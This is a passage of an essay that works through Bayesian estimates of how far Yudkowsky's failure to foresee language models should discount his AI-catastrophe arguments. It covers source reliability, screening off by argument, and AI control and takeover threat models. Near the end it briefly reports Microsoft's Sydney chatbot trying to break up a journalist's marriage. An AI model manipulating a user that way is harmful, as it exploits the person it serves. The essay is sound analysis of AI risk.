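Suppose 60% of reliable people would have failed to foresee language models, and 90% of unreliable ones. Then

*r* = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

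So the miss lowers the theorist's reliability, *r*, only from 0.5 to 0.4. If just 10% of reliable people would have mispredicted, *r* falls to 0.1.

The history of the field supports the smaller discounts. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), the journalist Robert Wright recalls writing about Geoffrey Hinton when neural networks were still outside the mainstream. Most researchers then wanted machines to reason by manipulating symbols. A mistake shared by most of a field is weak evidence about the judgment of any one member.

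But besides failing to foresee language models, Yudkowsky confidently underrated computing power while Hanson was telling him that it mattered. A reliable person would have been less likely to make that second mistake, so a reader should use figures somewhere between the two cases.

His successes belong in the same calculation. Suppose half of reliable people and a fifth of unreliable ones would have predicted, as he did, that one AI would handle many kinds of work. With the milder version of the miss, adding this success raises *r* from 0.4 to about 0.63, above its starting value. A reader who counts only the mistakes will apply too large a discount.

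A theorist's unreliability also doesn't make the opposite of what they say likely to be true. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two mathematical models of learning from a source one doesn't fully trust. In the model of the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, an unreliable source makes statements at random, so a listener who becomes certain that a source is unreliable ignores it. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model also allows for sources that are systematically wrong, and a listener who thinks they have found one believes the opposite of whatever it claims.

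Yudkowsky's record fits the first description much better, because he was right about some things and wrong about others. Someone who treats his mistakes about hardware as evidence that AI is safe is assuming he is systematically wrong. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) notes that when opposing groups treat each other as systematically wrong, their beliefs can quickly move to opposite extremes. Simulated societies built on Olsson's model typically split in this way.

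### Putting the two channels together

The reader should now move toward the theorist's 80% only if the theorist is reliable *and* the argument carries over. If the two are independent, the chance of both is *r* × *s*, and the formula becomes

estimate = 0.05 + 0.75 × *r* × *s*

Before the miss, the reader had no reason to doubt that the argument applied to the AI people would build, so *s* was 1. With *r* at 0.5, the estimate was 42.5%. This matches the earlier figure, which came from full trust in the theorist and *s* = 0.5, because halving either number has the same effect. After the miss, with *s* at 0.5, the estimate is 20% if *r* is 0.4 and about 9% if *r* is 0.1.

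| Chance that the argument carries over (*s*) | Theorist fully trusted (*r* = 1) | Miss tells the reader nothing about reliability (*r* = 0.5) | Most reliable people would also have missed (*r* = 0.4) | Few reliable people would have missed (*r* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 39% | 32% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 24% | 20% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 9% | 8% | 6% |

In the middle row, if the miss was a common one, the first channel lowers the estimate from 42.5% to about 24%, and the loss of trust in the theorist lowers it by only another four points. If few reliable people would have missed, the loss of trust lowers it by fifteen points.

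A reader can easily count the same mistake in both channels. They might set *s* at 0.5 after studying the argument, then reduce it to 0.4 because someone who was wrong about computing power has probably made other mistakes. But *r* already covers that suspicion, and counting it twice lowers the estimate from 20% to 17%. The reader can avoid this by setting *s* according to which premises need the old mechanism, as if the author were anonymous, and letting the track record affect only *r*.

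Readers can also count one mistake several times within the second channel. Yudkowsky was wrong about hardware, about team size and about whether one project could keep its improvements to itself. If these errors were independent and each had the milder 60% and 90% figures, *r* would fall to about 0.23. But all three follow largely from his belief that a few deep insights mattered more than anything else, so they are closer to one error than to three. Similarly, Ngo suggests halving an overconfident forecaster's figure before giving it any weight, but a reader who halves the 80% and also lowers *r* for overconfidence has corrected for it twice.

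The starting value of *r* may matter more than the miss. Even odds are generous for a stranger who predicts catastrophe. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a surprising claim lowers trust in the person who makes it, even before anyone checks their record. The model assumes that reliable sources are always right and, by default, that unreliable ones are as likely to assert a thing as to deny it. Suppose a reader gives a catastrophe a 5% chance, has even odds on the theorist's reliability, and then hears the theorist flatly assert that the catastrophe will happen. Under the equations that Merdes and colleagues give, the chance of catastrophe rises to only about 14%, and trust in the theorist falls from 50% to 9%. With the two versions of the miss included, the chance of catastrophe is 11% or 6%. The discount is only three to eight percentage points because the reader already had little trust in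 the theorist.

People reason roughly like this. In online experiments, Collins and colleagues showed participants ordinary claims, such as that drinking plenty is one of the best remedies for a bad cough, and surprising ones, such as that Valium is. They attributed each claim to a reliable source, such as a nurse, or an unreliable one, such as a drug addict. Participants trusted sources less after surprising claims, and believed claims more when they came from a source they trusted. A skeptic can reasonably trust Yudkowsky less because his conclusion seems unlikely, but can't then use that distrust as a further reason to doubt the conclusion.

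### Readers who can check the argument

The second channel exists because most readers can't tell for themselves whether an argument is good. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains why this channel matters less for readers who can.

Suppose a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time while it runs and never otherwise. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery sidewalk is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, whether or not it is night. Night matters only because it affects the sprinkler, so knowing whether the sprinkler is on *screens off* the time of day.

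Yudkowsky argued that an expert's opinion is connected to the truth through arguments, because true claims tend to have good arguments behind them and experts believe the claims after seeing those arguments. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent make the same strange claim about rocks, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if both then give the same full technical case, and you understand it and check the references, it hardly matters who made it.

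By this reasoning, a reader who has checked the case for AI risk can mostly ignore Yudkowsky's errors about hardware, but also the fact that he is more than 90% sure and that he thought of the argument first.

Partial checking shrinks the second channel but doesn't remove it. Suppose the reader can verify 80% of what decides whether the argument works and has to take the other 20% on trust. Then *r* × *s* becomes *s* × (0.8 + 0.2*r*). At *s* = 0.5, the estimate is 38% if *r* is 0.4 and 36% if *r* is 0.1. The harsher view of the theorist lowers the estimate by only about two percentage points, compared with eleven for a reader who can't check anything.

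Yudkowsky admitted that authority never becomes completely irrelevant. A good expert is more likely to know about evidence against the argument that you won't find by checking only the evidence you were given. Some steps also depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire. In the comments, Hanson added that people rarely publish full technical cases for audiences able to follow them, and that the published arguments are often a small part of what convinced the author. Many years later, another commenter wrote that popular cranks do well partly because their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical details. A partial check may miss a single flaw that ruins the argument.

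All these limits apply to AI risk. Anyone can see that a machine can't win at chess while switched off, but nobody can verify how hard it will be to control a system that doesn't exist yet. Collier and Harms both know this literature well but disagreed about whether the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book needs a sudden jump in AI's abilities. If they can't easily agree on which premises the argument needs, a newcomer shouldn't claim to have checked 80% of it.

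### Which claims should lose the most?

The discount should vary across Yudkowsky's claims, because some depend much more on the old mechanism than others do.

The most confident estimates of catastrophe should be discounted the most. Suppose catastrophe is certain if the argument is sound and has a 5% chance if it isn't. Someone who puts the overall risk at 99% then has to be about 98.9% sure that the argument is sound. An estimate of 90% requires being about 89% sure, and an estimate of 10% requires being only about 5% sure. One serious mistake about how people would build AI makes it very hard to be 98.9% sure of a long argument about what AI will do, but it hardly affects someone who needs to be only 5% sure.

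Garfinkel's criticism was also mainly about confidence. In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he said his main claim was about how sure anyone in the 2000s could reasonably have been of a fast takeoff. The arguments for it had large gaps then, and its proponents hadn't yet answered many possible objections. A number of people changed their minds when other writers later published the case for a slow takeoff. He also said he would add caveats to his example about coherence arguments, or leave it out, because commenters had shown him a more charitable reading of Yudkowsky.

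Predictions of dates and speeds should get nearly as large a discount. A forecast of when a small team will have a deep insight doesn't help predict when companies will have built enough data centers. Someone who changes their mind about the method has to work out the date again, so *s* is close to zero for any date based on the old method.

Policies are more complicated because they depend on both the danger and how people could prevent it. MIRI argued in *MIRI's Approach* that trial and error would not be good enough for a superintelligent agent, and that developers would need unusually high confidence in its safety before testing it online. That goal makes sense however the agent is built. MIRI's plan for reaching it deserves a much larger discount, because much of the plan, such as having an AI prove that changes to its code were safe, suited a program that people had designed and could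 reason about.

Collier makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed limit of eight unmonitored top chips. She thinks the proposal is hard to separate from their beliefs about AI, such as the belief that the danger will come from one superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter. She also reports that mainstream safety organizations expect such a policy to wreck the world economy. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms replies that eight of these chips cost more than $200,000, so few people would notice the limit, and that existing AI tools could keep running. He also points out that the book allows for thousands of superhuman AIs.

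The failed prediction makes their proposal better in one respect, since monitoring chips is practical only because advanced AI turned out to need so many of them. The discount should therefore apply mainly to the very low limit, and much less to monitoring large data centers.

The bare claim that the risk is serious should be discounted least. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of a possible disaster before its last launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning, but officials still had to decide using rough judgments. If the possible harm is great enough, a modest probability is a good reason to act. The lowest figure in the table is 6%, and Garfinkel described his own estimate, in the low-to-mid single digits, as in some sense "still extremely high".

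Most of that 6% comes from the 5% the reader started with, though. A reader who starts at 0.1%, close to the median skeptic in the 2023 study of disagreements about AI, would end at 16% with *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.4, and at about 0.9% with both at 0.1.

This result should make the reader suspicious of the formula, because it would give nearly as much weight to anyone else who confidently predicts a catastrophe. Suppose twenty people each predict a different catastrophe, and the formula gives each prediction a 16% chance. If the catastrophes are independent, the formula implies a 97% chance that at least one will happen. Critics call a related problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone can demand anything by threatening a large enough disaster, however unlikely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. But the reader is still trying to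 decide how much to believe those claims. It is better to give a high starting value of *r* only to people with some independent support. Yudkowsky has some, because he took AI seriously before most people did and because several people who predicted language models better than he did are also worried.

### When the mistake should increase concern

The calculation so far assumes that the theorist's figure stays at 80% if the argument carries over. It could also go up if trained systems are harder to inspect than designed ones.

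An example in *MIRI's Approach* illustrates the problem. In 2002, researchers used a simple form of simulated evolution to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. One of the resulting designs didn't use the built-in capacitors, which human engineers consider essential for such a circuit. MIRI used the example to show why trial and error is risky, and the example fits modern AI much better than it fits a seed AI.

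Suppose the theorist's figure for trained AI is 95%. For a reader who has checked the whole argument, the estimate was 80% and is now 0.95*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*), which is above 80% only if *s* is more than about 0.83. For a reader who relies on the theorist's word, with *r* at 0.4, the estimate would be 41% even if the argument certainly carried over, down from 42.5%. So the mistake should increase concern only for readers who have good reasons of their own to think the argument carries over.

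There are two objections to raising the estimate at all. The first comes from *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), where 1a3orn argues that probably nobody could have built anything more readable, and that the apparent obscurity of these networks has almost nothing to do with deep learning. On this view, a hand-designed AI of the same ability would have been just as hard to understand, so trained AI is no worse than the alternative. But anyone whose earlier estimate was low because they expected to be able to read an AI's goals in its code should still raise it.

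Collier objects that training may also make AI safer, because the most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. Her example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that declared its love for a journalist in 2023 and tried to break up his marriage. She notes that open hostility like Sydney's had become extremely rare by September 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. But she doesn't expect the methods that fixed this to work on much more capable systems. Human writing may make a system's goals less strange while the network makes them harder to check, and a reader has to weigh both effects before raising or lowering the 80%.
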